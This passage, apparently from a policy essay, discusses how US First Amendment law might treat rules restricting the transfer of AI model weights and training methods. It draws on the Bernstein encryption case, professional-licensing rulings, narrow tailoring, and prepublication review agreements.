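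Another reply is that the law may regulate what software does without regulating ideas. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld restrictions on files for making guns and a prosecution for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach, but not model weights, which only machines can read. A rule against handing weights to a foreign company would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule against explaining an optimiser to its engineers.

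The 1990s fight over encryption shows how a court might treat the second kind of rule. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and teach the method behind it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He won in the trial court and before an appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government had relaxed its rules. His victory is therefore at most persuasive authority, but a machine-learning professor who needed a licence to lecture would make nearly the same argument.

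States may license professions whose work consists largely of speech, but only within limits. In 2017 Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 for unlicensed engineering after he criticised the timing of yellow traffic lights and called himself an engineer. A federal court sided with him the next year. A regime that required a licence to call oneself an AI researcher, or to criticise a training method in public, would probably lose in court too.

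If a rule restricts speech because of its content, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher explain that a narrowly tailored rule must not restrict much more speech than its purpose requires, or much less. These requirements are close to precision and recall. In the example above, "A or B" would restrict 6,600 people needlessly, and "A and B" would miss 400 who matter. No court uses a numerical cut-off, and the Supreme Court has held that a narrowly tailored rule need not be perfect. Still, measuring the rule's errors would strengthen the government's case.

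Governments have more freedom to restrict people who accept limits in return for access. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication, and he lost the profits from his book. Vetted persons could sign a similar promise about protected weights and methods. It is less certain that a court would enforce the promise if a law required a private company's staff to sign it.

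Clause 5 exempts publishing and open teaching, so the sample definition avoids the hardest of these cases. But a restricted person who could not get permission to train a foreign company could still post the same lesson publicly online. Her former employer might be able to sue her under trade-secret law, though by then the foreign company would have the method.
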